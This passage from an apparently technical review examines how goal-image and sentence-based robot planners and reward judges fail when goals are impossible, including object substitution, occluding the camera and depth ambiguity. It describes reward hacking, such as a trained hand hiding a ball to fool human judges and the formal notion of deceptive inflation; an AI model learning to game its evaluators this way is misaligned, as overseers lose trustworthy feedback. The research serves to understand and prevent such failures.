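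Grasp2Vec comes closer to a test of distances, because it used the similarity between two embeddings as a reward. In the simulated task of Jang, Devin and colleagues (2018), in *Grasp2Vec*, a robot gets a picture of one object and has to pick it out of a bin with up to six objects, all different. After each grasp, the robot holds the object up to the camera. The reward is the similarity between that image's embedding and the goal's. The percentages of grasps that picked up the right object were:

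| Training signal | Right object |
|---|---|
| Any successful grasp counts | 18.3% |
| Relabelling only | 50.4% |
| Relabelling and autoencoder similarity | 18.7% |
| Relabelling and Grasp2Vec similarity | 80.1% |
| True object labels | 83.9% |

Relabelling treats whatever the robot picked up as if it had been the goal, which gives the policy a correct example without any measure of similarity. Adding the autoencoder's similarity measure made the policy much worse than relabelling alone, and no better than one that grabbed objects indiscriminately. This is probably because two pictures of a gripper holding something are mostly gripper and background, so every grasp earned nearly the full reward.

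Grasp2Vec is trained so that the embedding of a bin before a grasp, minus its embedding afterwards, matches the embedding of the object in the gripper. The bin has lost only that object, so the training rewards features that identify objects wherever they lie. Jang and colleagues still show a case where two different mugs have similar features and the best match is on the wrong one, and another where the match has the right colours but the wrong shape.

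A real robot compared the goal's embedding with every location in its camera image and reached for the best match. There is always a best match, even when the goal object isn't in the bin. However, the robot also used a wrist camera to compare the object it had grasped with the goal, and dropped the object if the similarity was below 0.7. It picked up the right object in 80.8% of trials with familiar objects and 62.9% with new ones. If the goal object were missing, the robot would presumably keep picking up and dropping objects until it ran out of time or found one similar enough to pass.

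The same kind of error occurs in newer systems. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a robot that must find its user's cup among similar objects by comparing embeddings. In one type of failure, another object matches better than the user's cup, so the software highlights that object in the camera image and the robot handles it instead.

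### Stopping at the wrong chair

Mobile robots face a related problem when they must find an object from a photograph. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) defines success as reaching the pictured object itself, so stopping at another chair of the same model counts as a failure. Because the robot moves no objects, these experiments test only whether it recognises the right one.

*Navigating to Objects Specified by Images* (Krantz, Gervet and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that matches small distinctive details between the photograph and the robot's current view, and goes to the object once the matches are strong enough. It succeeded in 56% of simulated runs. The researchers examined 100 failures and found that 23 came from false matches, often because the robot had correctly recognised something in the photograph's background. At that rate, false matches caused about one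 run in ten to fail. In 41 of the failures, the most common problem was that the system had the right object in view but didn't recognise it.

Krantz and colleagues also tried comparing whole images, using pooled features from CLIP or from a standard image classifier. Success fell to 10% and 14%, respectively. The robots used up all 1,000 steps in 92% and 86% of runs rather than settling for the wrong object, apparently because no view passed the similarity threshold. Lowering the threshold for the classifier didn't help. With poor features, a robot that uses a threshold may therefore search until time runs out, while a planner that takes the best available score has to choose something.

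Later work reports wrong matches at a similar or lower rate. In *AnyImageNav* (2026), 15.0% of 174 failures happened because the robot accepted a different place that looked like the photograph, usually in buildings with symmetrical furniture or identical rooms. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (2023) classified 100 failures in searches for a category of object, such as "bed". The robot stopped at an object that wasn't the goal in 19 of them and went to an object from a similar category in another 6.

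### Reaching for an object that isn't there

Some researchers have removed the requested object, but only in tests where the goal was stated in words. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested a policy that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. With the bottle gone, the arm still went to its usual place and closed the gripper on nothing. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. The policy had evidently memorised a movement, and the arm didn't reach for a substitute.

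Memorised movements can also make an arm pick up the wrong object, even when it looks nothing like the right one. If someone puts another object in the bottle's usual place, an arm that returns there will pick up that object. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes two forms of memorised movement by asking for a different object in a familiar scene. Three policies (OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA) went to the place used in the scene's original task, while policies of the π family went to the place where the newly requested object had been during training. Neither group reliably went to the requested object's position in the current image.

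A latent-distance planner computes its movements anew from the goal image, so it is less likely to repeat memorised movements. Its search can still favour movements that were common in the world model's training data, because the model predicts their results more accurately. An experiment in which the red mug is missing would therefore need to vary where the blue mug starts and where the goal image shows the red one. If the blue mug ended up in the pictured place each time, memory would be a poor explanation.

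Some benchmarks already test language instructions that refer to absent objects. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) includes instructions that name objects missing from the scene, and *VLN-NF* (2026) sends a robot to look for something that isn't in the room, where the correct answer is "not found". Similar tests could use the same scenes and give the robot a goal image photographed before the object was removed.

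## Blocking or exploiting the camera's view

Object substitution requires the arm to carry a stand-in to the right place. Sometimes the arm can produce a similar image with less effort by using the camera's position. It can line up two objects along the camera's line of sight so that they seem to touch, although one is well in front of the other. It can also cover a single spot to hide an unwanted object or a gap where an object is missing, or block the lens to hide the whole scene.

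### What a single camera can't measure

Put the camera at the origin and let Z be the distance straight ahead. A point at (X, Y, Z) then appears in the image at

(fX/Z, fY/Z)

where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling X, Y and Z puts the point twice as far away but leaves its place in the image unchanged. Every point on a line through the camera therefore lands on the same pixel, and an object's place in the image gives its direction but not its distance.

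Apparent size depends on distance, but only weakly. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and covers 45 degrees, so the focal length f is about 270 pixels. An 8 cm wide gripper should be touching a target 1.5 m away. If the gripper is 10 cm too far to the left, it appears 18 pixels out of place. If it is 10 cm too close to the camera along the line of sight, its centre doesn't move in the image and its width grows from 14.4 pixels to 15.4. Shadows may also reveal the distance, but a judge who misses the one-pixel difference in width and has no shadow to use can't distinguish this image from one of success.

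*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cube resting on another cube and a cube standing behind it. If the cubes are 5 cm wide and the camera is 60 cm above the table and 1 m away, a second cube on the table about 10 cm behind the first appears where a stacked cube would, but about 9% smaller. Knowing that the second cube rests on the table would establish its distance, but the judge has to decide whether it does.

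Robots also make this mistake when there is no score to exploit. *InstructVLA* (2025) reports that its policy, which has only one fixed camera, sometimes missed an object even though the gripper looked aligned with it in the image. A gripper stopping in front of its target is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training rewarded stopping there.

### The hand in front of the ball

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind. Human judges watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. The software fitted a reward function to their choices, trained the robot to maximise it, then showed the judges new clips to compare. When the task was to grasp a ball, the robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so the judges believed it was holding the ball.

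*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the judges having only one viewpoint. OpenAI kept the viewpoint and added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to estimate depth. The post says this dealt with the problem, but gives no figures for how often the hand fooled people before or after.

### The gripper on the camera's axis

Three Stanford students measured a similar effect in a 2025 final course report, using FetchReach, a simulated task in which an arm has to bring its gripper to a red target in the air. Gemma-3, a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model from Google, received a rendered image and a written description of the goal, but no goal image. It answered with a number that served as the reward.

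Before training, the students checked how well this reward tracked the true distance between gripper and target. When the two lay in a plane parallel to the image, the correlation between the reward and closeness was 0.6. When they lay one behind the other, it was −0.2, so the reward carried no useful information about depth.

They then trained a policy on the reward and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final positions fell in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target. Only 7% of runs succeeded, meaning they ended within 0.05 units of the target (the report's discussion gives 0%).

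The students call this reward hacking, but the gripper could also end up in positions that only look right on camera without the policy having learned to exploit the camera's view. If the reward hardly changes along the camera's axis, training can correct sideways errors but not errors in depth, so the final positions will spread out along that axis.

To fix this, the students randomised the camera by giving half of the parallel simulations a front view and the other half a side view, so the same policy had to score well from both. The corridor disappeared, success rose to 41%, and 95% of runs ended within 0.12 units of the target. The evidence comes from one task and very few training runs, and the work has not been peer-reviewed, but the measurement before training agrees with the result after it.

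Larger studies find related errors but don't isolate the camera's axis. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. The robots reached 50% success on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini. In most of the failures, the judge gave a high score despite little real success. Across all the judges, recurring errors included misreading objects in incomplete views and giving partial credit for closeness or alignment when the task wasn't complete. These judges date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

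The paper's own judge, SOLE-R1, reached 50% on 24 tasks. Its training videos included runs that went wrong. When Schroeder and colleagues trained it only on expert runs, it gave too high a score to scenes that merely looked close to the goal, and robots exploited them more often. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), a judge gave full marks for putting a toy monkey on a towel, although the video doesn't clearly show the monkey resting there. The monkey could look much the same if it were held in the air in front of the towel.

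### When feedback depends on what the judge can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens in general when people judge a run from an incomplete view of it. Let G(s) be the true value of a run s, and O(s) the video of it. The judge doesn't know which run produced the video, so has a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that the video shows run s′. The judge then values the run at

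G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all runs s′

Standard training on such feedback assumes that the judge knows everything, so it learns G_obs and optimizes the policy for average G_obs instead of average G.

A policy that looks best but isn't has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than one that is best but doesn't look it, so the gap between the two averages is larger for the first policy. This gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so people must overestimate the first policy more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better and people overestimate it more, and overjustification when people underestimate a policy less but its true value is lower. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever a given run always produces the same video.

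The 2017 hand can illustrate both, with invented numbers. A successful grasp is worth 1, and half of all attempts succeed. When an attempt fails, the ball visibly rolls away and the judge gives 0. When the hand hides the ball, the judge believes with probability p that the hand is holding it. After a successful grasp, the hand can also hold the ball out to the side, which removes all doubt but takes extra time and lowers the value to 0.9.

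| What the hand does | True average value | Apparent value, p = 0.7 | Apparent value, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers in front of the ball | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Grasps the ball, hidden from the camera | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Grasps the ball and shows it | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With trusting judges (p = 0.7), hovering wins, which is deceptive inflation. With sceptical judges (p = 0.3), the hand learns to show the ball, which is a fairly harmless case of overjustification. The plain grasp is the best policy, but it doesn't win for any p, because hovering produces the same picture every time and a real grasp produces it only half the time.

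Judges who knew exactly what the policy does and reasoned perfectly would not make this error on average. They would know that this hand always hovers, so p would be 0. The error arises when judges interpret a trained robot's video as if an ordinary robot had produced it.

The software could instead take the judge's limited view into account, but feedback still may not determine the true values. With p = 0.7, the judge's reaction to a hidden ball reveals only the mixture 0.7 × (value of a grasp) + 0.3 × (value of hovering). This equals 0.7 if a grasp is worth 1 and hovering 0, but also if a grasp is worth 0 and hovering about 2.3. Other comparisons may or may not rule out the second pair. In four small test cases about installing software, Lang and colleagues found that standard training never produced the best policy, while training that modelled the judge's belief produced it in three.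 They attribute one of those three successes to luck. Their method also requires knowing the judge's belief, which is hard to measure in real people.

### From judges to a goal image

Those judges all looked for signs of success. A latent-distance planner instead compares the whole image with a goal image, so we can only infer how far the results apply to it.

Part of the formal argument also applies here, because two scenes with the same image get the same distance, just as two runs with the same video get the same value. But the planner has no belief to correct. White lines on the floor wouldn't help it the way they helped the human judges, because the lines would appear in both the goal image and the current one and mostly cancel out.

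Lining objects up in the camera's view probably carries over best. In the example above, a gripper 10 cm too close to the camera appears one pixel too wide, and the image's patches are 14 pixels across. Scenes that differ only along the line of sight therefore score almost the same, and small prediction errors could hide the difference.

The same geometry matters when the goal is out of reach. Suppose the photograph shows the red mug on a shelf 2 m from the camera, but the mug is now on the table and the arm can reach only 1.6 m from the camera. The arm could hold the mug up in front of the shelf, where it would appear in the right place but 25% too large. However, the arm would also appear in the picture, and the patches it covers would usually worsen the match with the photograph more than the mug improves it.

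Covering a spot helps only if the cover looks more like the photograph than what it hides. Suppose the photograph shows bare table at A, but a mug is stuck there, covering 6 patches that each differ from the table by 1.0. If the robot does nothing, the total difference is 6. A board of nearly the same colour as the table, brought in from outside the view, might cover 10 patches that each differ by 0.2, reducing the total to 2. The gripper would be a poor cover because the rest of the arm would come into view with it.

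When the goal is a photograph of the full scene, as in the mug example, blocking the lens should rarely help, because every covered patch lowers the score. A judge that looks only for signs of success doesn't penalize hiding the rest of the scene, though a completely dark image shows no such signs either. The risk is greater when the score rewards the absence of something, such as a mug, because a blocked view doesn't show it. Agents in a toy world have learned to obstruct a camera for reward.

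A photograph protects less well if the decisive part was already hidden when someone took it. If the gripper had its back to the camera and covered the mug completely, an empty gripper in the same pose produces the same picture, so the distance is zero. If 2 of the mug's 6 patches showed past the fingers, the empty gripper's distance is only 2. The photographer can avoid this by choosing an angle that shows both the mug and the fingers.

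### Adding a second camera

A second camera placed to the side shows an error in depth as a sideways error. If the two lines of sight meet at a right angle, the gripper that is 10 cm too close to one camera appears 18 pixels out of place in the other. If they are only 10 degrees apart, the shift is about 3 pixels, so a second camera mounted next to the first adds little.

The judge also has to combine the views well. Tu and colleagues adapted Robometer, the reward model that hardly distinguished the drawers, to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1. On cube stacking viewed from well off to the side, the average error with one camera was 0.135. Scoring two cameras separately and averaging the scores did not help (0.143), but processing both images together reduced the error to 0.045. Averaging gives a misleading view as much weight as a clear one, whereas a model that processes both images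 can use the clear view to interpret the other.

That version also received the cameras' positions, but joint processing without them still reduced the error on a cube-picking task from 0.101 to 0.049. On a real arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the full version's error was 0.081, compared with 0.103 for averaging. Tu and colleagues scored only recorded runs, and the real-arm recordings contained no failures. They haven't trained a robot on the new scores, so nobody knows whether it would find a pose that wrongly looks successful from both cameras.

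The simplest way for a latent-distance planner to use two cameras is to take a goal photograph with each and add the two distances. The total is zero only if the scene matches both photographs. If no attainable scene does, the planner may still choose one that matches one photograph closely and the other badly. Using the larger of the two distances instead of their sum would limit this, but this suggestion is untested. The world model would also have to predict both views.

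Two cameras can still share a blind spot. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) shows an ordinary task, putting a bowl in a drawer, in which the bowl is hard to locate from the main camera because the drawer, another object and the robot's own arm block the view. On six tasks with hidden objects in *UniviewVLA* (2026), a policy with a scene camera and a wrist camera succeeded in 40.0% of trials. Adding a third camera raised this to 66.3%, but only from 4% to 16% on the task with a heavily hidden switch.

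*UniviewVLA* did better still, at 73.3%, by using a world model to generate the missing views. Generated views may help a robot choose its movements, but they are a weaker basis for judging success. They show what usually lies behind a gripper in that pose, so they could show a mug when the gripper is empty.

### Wrist cameras and depth

A wrist camera looks past the fingers from the robot's side, so it can reveal an empty grip that a fixed camera misses. But its view changes as the arm moves. *MV-UMI* (2025) describes robots that had only a wrist camera and picked up a bottle but failed to place it, because the image didn't show which side of the rack had the empty slot. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) likewise finds that once the target leaves the wrist image, the policy has little other information to use.

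Adding a wrist camera to the reward has had mixed results. In *MVR* (2026), a reward based on videos from outside viewpoints gave an average success rate of 0.54 on ten Meta-World tasks. Adding a wrist camera changed the average to 0.51, a difference well within the margin of error. The wrist camera clearly helped with pushing an object past a wall and unplugging a peg, where contact matters, but results were slightly worse on tasks where coarse arm movements were enough.

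In a latent-distance planner, using a goal image from a wrist camera could also worsen the existing problem of giving the arm's pose too much weight relative to the object, because the whole image shifts whenever the hand moves.

Robots don't necessarily use the extra view well, either. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) found that five of six policies depended more on the wrist camera than on the fixed one when one image was out of date or missing. It also gave policies contradictory views, for example about whether an object was there, and warns that a policy could achieve a high success rate in that test by ignoring one camera rather than resolving the conflict.

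Measuring depth is the most direct way to tell whether objects that line up in the camera's view are touching. A depth camera measures the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel, so it can distinguish a gripper touching its target from one 10 cm in front of it. The measurements are less reliable on small, shiny objects and in poor light, as *ZeroMimic* (2025) found with drawer handles. Some systems instead learn to predict depth from an ordinary camera's images. In *QDepth-VLA* (2025), a single-camera policy trained to do this succeeded 85.4% of the time on average, against 77.7% for a comparable policy without that training. However, a depth prediction from one image relies on the same faint cues as any other judgement from that image. Even a perfect depth camera measures only the nearest surface, so it can't tell whether a closed hand seen from the back is holding a ball.

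## Which kinds of goal invite look-alike solutions

In the mug example, the goal is a photograph of the same table from the same camera. A goal can also be an internet picture, a model-generated image, a cut-out of one object, a set of coordinates or a sentence. The room for a look-alike depends on how easily the goal can describe something impossible without anyone noticing, and on which departures from it carry no penalty for the planner.

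### Photographs from the same scene and from elsewhere

A photograph of the same scene does fairly well on both counts. Someone set up the scene to photograph it, so it was possible at the time, though perhaps only for a person with a longer reach than the robot's. Almost every visible difference from the photograph also raises the planner's cost. If the photograph shows both mugs, taking the blue one away from B raises the cost, which was enough to prevent the substitution in the mug example.

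A picture from another kitchen doesn't match the robot's table even when the task is complete. Suppose the picture shows a red mug on a wooden table, but the robot's table is white. Each patch of white table differs from the wood by 0.4. With only the blue mug present, the cost starts at 109.6: 6 for the missing mug at A, 6 for the blue mug at B and 97.6 for the other 244 patches. Moving the blue mug to A lowers the cost to 101.8. With only the red mug present, at A, the cost would have been 100, so the substitution is hard to detect from the final cost.

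With the foreign background, a planner can also reduce the mismatch by covering the table. A wooden chopping board that differs from the pictured wood by 0.1 per patch reduces the mismatch by 12 if it covers 40 patches of white table. Moving the blue mug to A reduces it by only 7.8, so a planner that can do just one of these would fetch the chopping board.

### Goals that cover only one object

An obvious remedy is to mask the photograph so that only the patches showing the red mug count. This removes the background, and also the arm, which accounted for most of the distance in Meta-World. But it also removes the penalty for moving anything else. The table below uses the photograph of both mugs and the same invented numbers as before, and assumes that a patch of covered lens differs from any pictured patch by 0.8.

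| Final scene, red mug missing | Whole photograph | Only the red mug's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved | 6 | 6 |
| Blue mug moved to A | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Empty gripper held over A | 37.6 | 3.6 |
| Lens covered | 204.8 | 4.8 |

Doing nothing scores best when the whole photograph is compared, but with the mask, every trick in the table scores better than doing nothing, and the substitution scores best. The mask removes the penalty for moving the gripper out of its pictured pose and, when the lens is covered, the penalty for mismatches in the 250 patches outside the mask.

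Extending the mask to every object that should stay in place would help. If it also covers the blue mug's patches at B, the penalty for moving that mug to A returns to 7.8. But the penalty for holding the gripper over A is still only 3.6, because the mask leaves out the arm's usual place and the table around A.

### Images that a model generates

Photographing the goal requires doing the task first, so several systems instead generate the goal image from an instruction. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced one such system, SuSIE. In SuSIE, an image-editing model trained first on internet pictures and then on robot videos receives the current camera image and an instruction such as "put the red mug in the corner". It edits the image to show the scene a little later, and a separate policy moves the arm towards this subgoal.

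The editing model learns which images tend to follow a given image and instruction. It doesn't calculate whether the arm can produce them. In its training videos, the mug is presumably on the table whenever the instruction mentions it. If the mug is in the kitchen, no edited image can fit both the camera image and the instruction, and training on successful videos gives the model little reason to leave the mug out. It can paint one in because a mug usually appears there. An impossible arm pose can arise in the same way, since the picture only has to look like an arm, and the model has no list of how far each joint can turn.

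The planner's choice then depends on how the model drew the mug. If the model adds a red mug at A and leaves the blue one at B, the image is equivalent to the photograph of both mugs, and doing nothing is better than substitution. If the model instead turns the blue mug red and moves it to A, leaving B empty, the image is equivalent to the photograph of the red mug alone, and substitution is better. Nobody appears to have measured which edit is more common.

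Generated plans sometimes contain impossible objects. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, tuned a video model to plan how a robot should arrange blocks on a table. They counted a plan as successful only if the last image showed the right arrangement, no block vanished, split or appeared from nowhere for a sustained stretch, and no block made an implausible jump. When the model generated every frame of a long task, blocks often disappeared or changed shape. In a maze task that used no camera, *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) found that the farthest of several generated subgoals sometimes lay inside a wall, while the nearest was consistently reachable.

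### Filtering the generated images

Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *GHIL-Glue*, tried to fix how the image generator and the policy work together. They found that generators often produce "off-task" images, which fit the current scene but make no progress on the instruction. If the robot follows one, the next image is generated from a worse starting point and can drift further from the task. Increasing the instruction's influence on the generator didn't solve this.

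To remedy this, Hatch and colleagues generate several candidate subgoals and pick the one that a classifier rates most likely to make progress. The classifier takes the current image, the candidate and the instruction as input. Its positive examples come from successful robot runs. Its negative examples were made by replacing the instruction or the goal image with a different one, or by reversing the order of the two images to teach the classifier which direction counts as progress.

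All of these training images are real frames, so the classifier is never trained on a painted-in mug labelled as a mistake. The swapped goal images may teach it to give lower ratings to candidates whose objects don't match the current scene, but a single extra mug is a subtler mismatch than a different scene. The classifier also only ranks the candidates, so if the red mug is missing and every candidate contains one, the software still passes the highest-rated candidate to the policy.

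The second part of the remedy deals with small flaws in generated images, such as shifted colours or slightly wrong shapes. Engineers often randomly vary the crop, brightness and hue of training images, normally applying the same variation to the current image and the goal image. Hatch and colleagues varied the two images separately, so the policy and the classifier learned to tolerate differences between them. Together, the two parts of the remedy raised success by an average of 27% in simulation and 23% on a real robot, relative to the original systems. However, a policy that has learned to ignore differences in hue between the current image and the goal image may be worse at telling a blue mug from a red one. The experiments weren't designed to measure this.

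More recent work also tries to choose subgoals that the robot can reach. Gao and colleagues give each pair of frames in a robot video a reachability score,

R = E[γ^τ]

where τ is the number of steps needed to get from the first frame to the second, γ is 0.95 and E is the average over attempts. A frame that is always ten steps away scores about 0.60. If half of the attempts never arrive, the score is 0.30, and if none do, it is zero. A second score measures progress on the task. The software then selects the sequence of frames with the best balance between easy transitions, progress and regular spacing, and Gao and colleagues train the video model to generate only such frames.

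The resulting subgoals were easier to reach than evenly spaced ones, and the whole system completed 91.2% of trials on LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of long tasks. However, the reachability score reflects what robots did in the recordings. Training on this score can help the video model avoid steps that are too long, but the recordings of a mug task include the mug, so they contain no example of what to generate when it is missing.

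*PILOT* (2026) instead uses a video model to generate evenly spaced subgoals and an action-conditioned world model to predict which movements lead towards them. The video doesn't have to show something the robot can execute, and the paper acknowledges that subgoals can be unreachable or badly timed. The world model can help rule out bad movements, but as long as the planner simply picks the best available one, an impossible subgoal still leads the robot to the nearest scene it can reach.

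### Coordinates and averaged targets

A person could instead specify the object's target position as three coordinates. These are easy to check against the arm's reach, which is harder to do with a picture. But a latent-distance planner needs an embedding as its goal, so something has to convert the coordinates into one.

Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026), in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, trained a small network to do this. Their planners use a simulated laser scanner instead of a camera. The scanner measures 10,000 points on the surfaces in the scene, and the encoder turns this point cloud into an embedding. The small network receives the target coordinates and learns, by minimising squared error, to output the embedding of a recorded scene in which the object is at those coordinates.

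The difficulty is that many scenes match the same target. With a cube at a given position, the arm can be almost anywhere. A network that minimises squared error then outputs the average of all the matching embeddings,

m(c) = E[z | c]

where c is the target position and z is the embedding of a scene that matches it. Oberweger and colleagues point out that this average may not be the embedding of any scene in the data, and the planner may be unable to attain it.

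For example, suppose the embedding represents the arm's angle as a point on a circle, and that in the recordings the arm is at either 0 or 90 degrees when the cube is in place. The two embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.5, 0.5). This point lies inside the circle, so no arm pose has that embedding. The closest pose is 45 degrees, whose embedding is about 0.29 away, but the arm was never at that angle when the cube was in place.

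The scene nearest to the average of the matching scenes also has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the planner looks for a compromise between them. This is harmful when the compromise moves the arm away from where the task needs it, but not when the arm's pose doesn't matter.

Giving the network the current embedding too reduces the problem. It then averages only over what could follow from the present scene, so objects that stay put remain in the target, though some uncertainty about the arm remains. On the cube task, one of the two world models succeeded in 72.0% of trials without the current embedding and 82.4% with it, compared with 84.2% for a real goal scan. A random policy succeeds in 46% of those trials, so leaving out the current embedding lost more than a quarter of the improvement over chance. With the other world model, the difference was less than one point. In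 the remaining three environments, the target specifies the state of everything that can move, and leaving out the current embedding made little difference.

Simulating a scan of the finished scene would not avoid the ambiguity. The software would have to invent a pose for the arm before it could produce the scan, and the arm might not be able to reach that pose.

None of these experiments removed the cube. Without it, the network would still output an embedding for the requested position, probably one that includes a cube, since every recorded scene had one. An object of the same shape could then substitute for the cube perfectly, because these point clouds contain positions but no colours, so the encoder treats a red mug and a blue mug of the same model as the same object.

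### A sentence as the target

A sentence specifies a goal even less precisely than a coordinate does. "The red object is at the green zone" is true of many scenes, but the planner needs a single target embedding. After repairing LeWM's encoder on SLIM, the benchmark with several small objects, Strohm and colleagues trained a separate network, the language head, that takes the current scene and a sentence and outputs a target embedding. The world model and the planner stay the same.

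In the tier where the pusher only has to reach a coloured zone, the language head succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 100% with a goal image. To test whether it used the named colour or had just learned where the target zone usually is, the team swapped the two zones, so that the wrong one was in the typical place. The pusher still ended nearer to the named zone in all 300 episodes, and it succeeded in 252 of them, compared with 253 without the swap.

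An earlier design of the language head, which received only the summary vector of the scene, not the individual patches, was less reliable. It hit the decoy twice and ended nearer to the named zone in 95 of 100 episodes. Access to the patches probably helps the network find the zone with the named colour.

One control, in which the sentence named a colour that appeared nowhere in the scene, comes close to setting an impossible goal. Success in the zone task fell from 88% to 10% for the language head tested, compared with 12% for a policy that always moves in one well-chosen direction. So the planner did not fall back on the usual target. But success here means arriving at the original zone, so we can't tell from this figure whether the pusher went to the other zone, wandered or stayed where it was. Recording its final position would make this control a direct test of a latent-distance planner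 with an impossible goal, though one stated in words.

Pushing an object was much harder. Given one sentence about the final state, the planner succeeded in 6% of medium trials and 4% of hard ones, compared with 30% and 17% with a goal image. A similar network that received the goal image instead of the sentence did almost as well as using the image directly, so the difficulty was in turning a sentence that fits many scenes into one useful embedding, not in the planner. The language head minimises squared error too, so averaging may contribute.

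Success rose to 25% in both tiers when the team supplied three sentences in turn, the first for getting behind the red object, the second for pushing it halfway, and the third for the final goal. Success fell back to 9% and 6% when the sentences used nouns that were new to the network. With images of the same three stages instead of sentences, it reached 62% and 55%.

The planner did well when it moved on to the next sentence as soon as the distance had dropped to a tenth of its initial value or stopped improving for three steps. It did worse when it had to wait for the simulator to confirm that a stage was complete, because most pushes never passed that test. Moving on when progress stalls helps if the object is there, but if the object is missing, the same rule would lead the pusher through all three stages with nothing to push.

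### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

CLIP offers a way to use a sentence without training a language head. The software can score a scene by the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the camera image and the goal sentence:

r(s) = cos(E_image(s), E_text(sentence))

In 2023, Juan Rocamonde and colleagues used this score as the only reward to train a simulated humanoid to kneel and do the splits. They could also supply a second sentence describing the starting point, such as "a humanoid robot", and reduce the influence of everything that doesn't distinguish the two sentences. This focuses the score on the requested change, but it also reduces the penalty for unrequested changes.

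The main difference between SLIM's language head and a CLIP sentence is that SLIM's target can include objects the instruction doesn't mention. The language head starts from the current scene, so its target can keep the other objects where they stand, and moving one of them then worsens the score. A CLIP sentence covers only what it mentions, so "a red mug in the corner" carries no penalty for moving the blue mug. CLIP is also poor at matching colours with objects, so a blue mug in the corner beside a red bowl might score nearly as well as a red mug there. If the red mug is missing, that may be the best score available.

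CLIP's scores may also be too coarse to register small changes on a table. In *Closed-Loop Visuomotor Control with Generative Expectation for Robotic Manipulation*, Bu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured the distance between a robot's camera images and the generated subgoals it was following. With CLIP, the distance varied by less than 0.06 over a run and fluctuated strongly, whereas with embeddings they trained for control, it ranged from about 0 to 0.9. They attribute CLIP's narrow range to irrelevant background. They compared images with images, but scoring an image against a sentence uses the same image encoder, so the background could outweigh the mug there too.

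### Asking for something that isn't there

A sentence has a clear advantage over a picture as a goal because it can name an object, such as "the red mug." Software can then look for the object and refuse if it isn't there. Current robot policies mostly don't do this. In *LIBERO-PRO*, for example, the arm grasped at salad dressing that was missing.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* is a more systematic test of eight models that take instructions. In one of its four task families, the instruction names an object or destination that isn't in the scene, but the scene is unchanged, so the object from the original instruction is still on the table. A robot that carries on as usual is acting on an object that nobody asked for, which is closer to object substitution than grasping at empty air is.

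The benchmark pairs each faulty instruction with the correct one for the same scene and starting position. Across all four families, which also include contradictory and physically impossible requests, the faulty instructions lowered completion of the original task by at least 17.3 percentage points for every model, and by 56.2 points for OpenVLA. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the models can partly refuse, because in pairs where the robot completed the normal task and failed the faulty one, it often still approached the original object. Over the first 20 actions, the average similarity between its path and the normal one was above 0.65 for every model, where 1 is the maximum. Telling the models to check the instruction first didn't reliably help, and it made some of them worse at ordinary tasks.

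These figures combine four kinds of fault, so we can't tell from them how often a robot handled another object because the requested one was absent. They do show that a failed task is poor evidence of a refusal. A policy that outputs only arm movements can refuse only by stopping, so researchers have to look at the arm's path as well as the result.

Adding an explicit way to refuse creates the opposite problem. In *VLN-NF*, simply adding "not found" to a navigating robot's options could make it give up before it had searched properly, because it could easily mistake an object outside the camera's view for a missing one.

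*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists kinds of instructions that a robot should decline, and the list is also useful for comparing verbal instructions with goal photographs. One kind asks for a state that already holds, such as closing a closed drawer. A latent-distance planner handles this correctly without special training because the distance is already close to zero, so doing nothing scores best. Another kind refers to "the mug" when there are several. A photograph usually shows which one is meant, unless the mugs look alike. When the requested object is missing, a person can compare the words of the instruction with the scene, but a planner given a photograph receives only a somewhat larger distance.

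### Goals of absence

Sometimes the goal is for something to be gone, as in "the table without the box". A photograph of the table without the box describes this well but doesn't show where the box should end up. If the photograph contains a large cereal carton and the robot pushes the box behind it, the resulting image is the same as if the robot had carried the box out of the room. Both scenes are at distance zero from the goal image, so the planner ranks them equally and will probably take whichever its search finds first, which favours the shorter move.

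When a mask marks the place where the box stood, the planner can also cover the box with anything that looks like the table. A goal written as a sentence may be worse still. In 2025, Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP-type models often treat a statement and its denial alike, so the score for "a table without a box" could go up when a box is in view. A reward that counts detected boxes avoids this problem, but the robot can satisfy it by blocking the camera.

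The simplest precaution is to include the object's intended location in the goal photograph. If the photograph shows the box on a shelf beside the empty table, hiding the box behind the carton leaves the shelf empty, so the scene doesn't match the photograph. This requires a camera that covers both the shelf and the table.

### Pictures for detail, words for what matters

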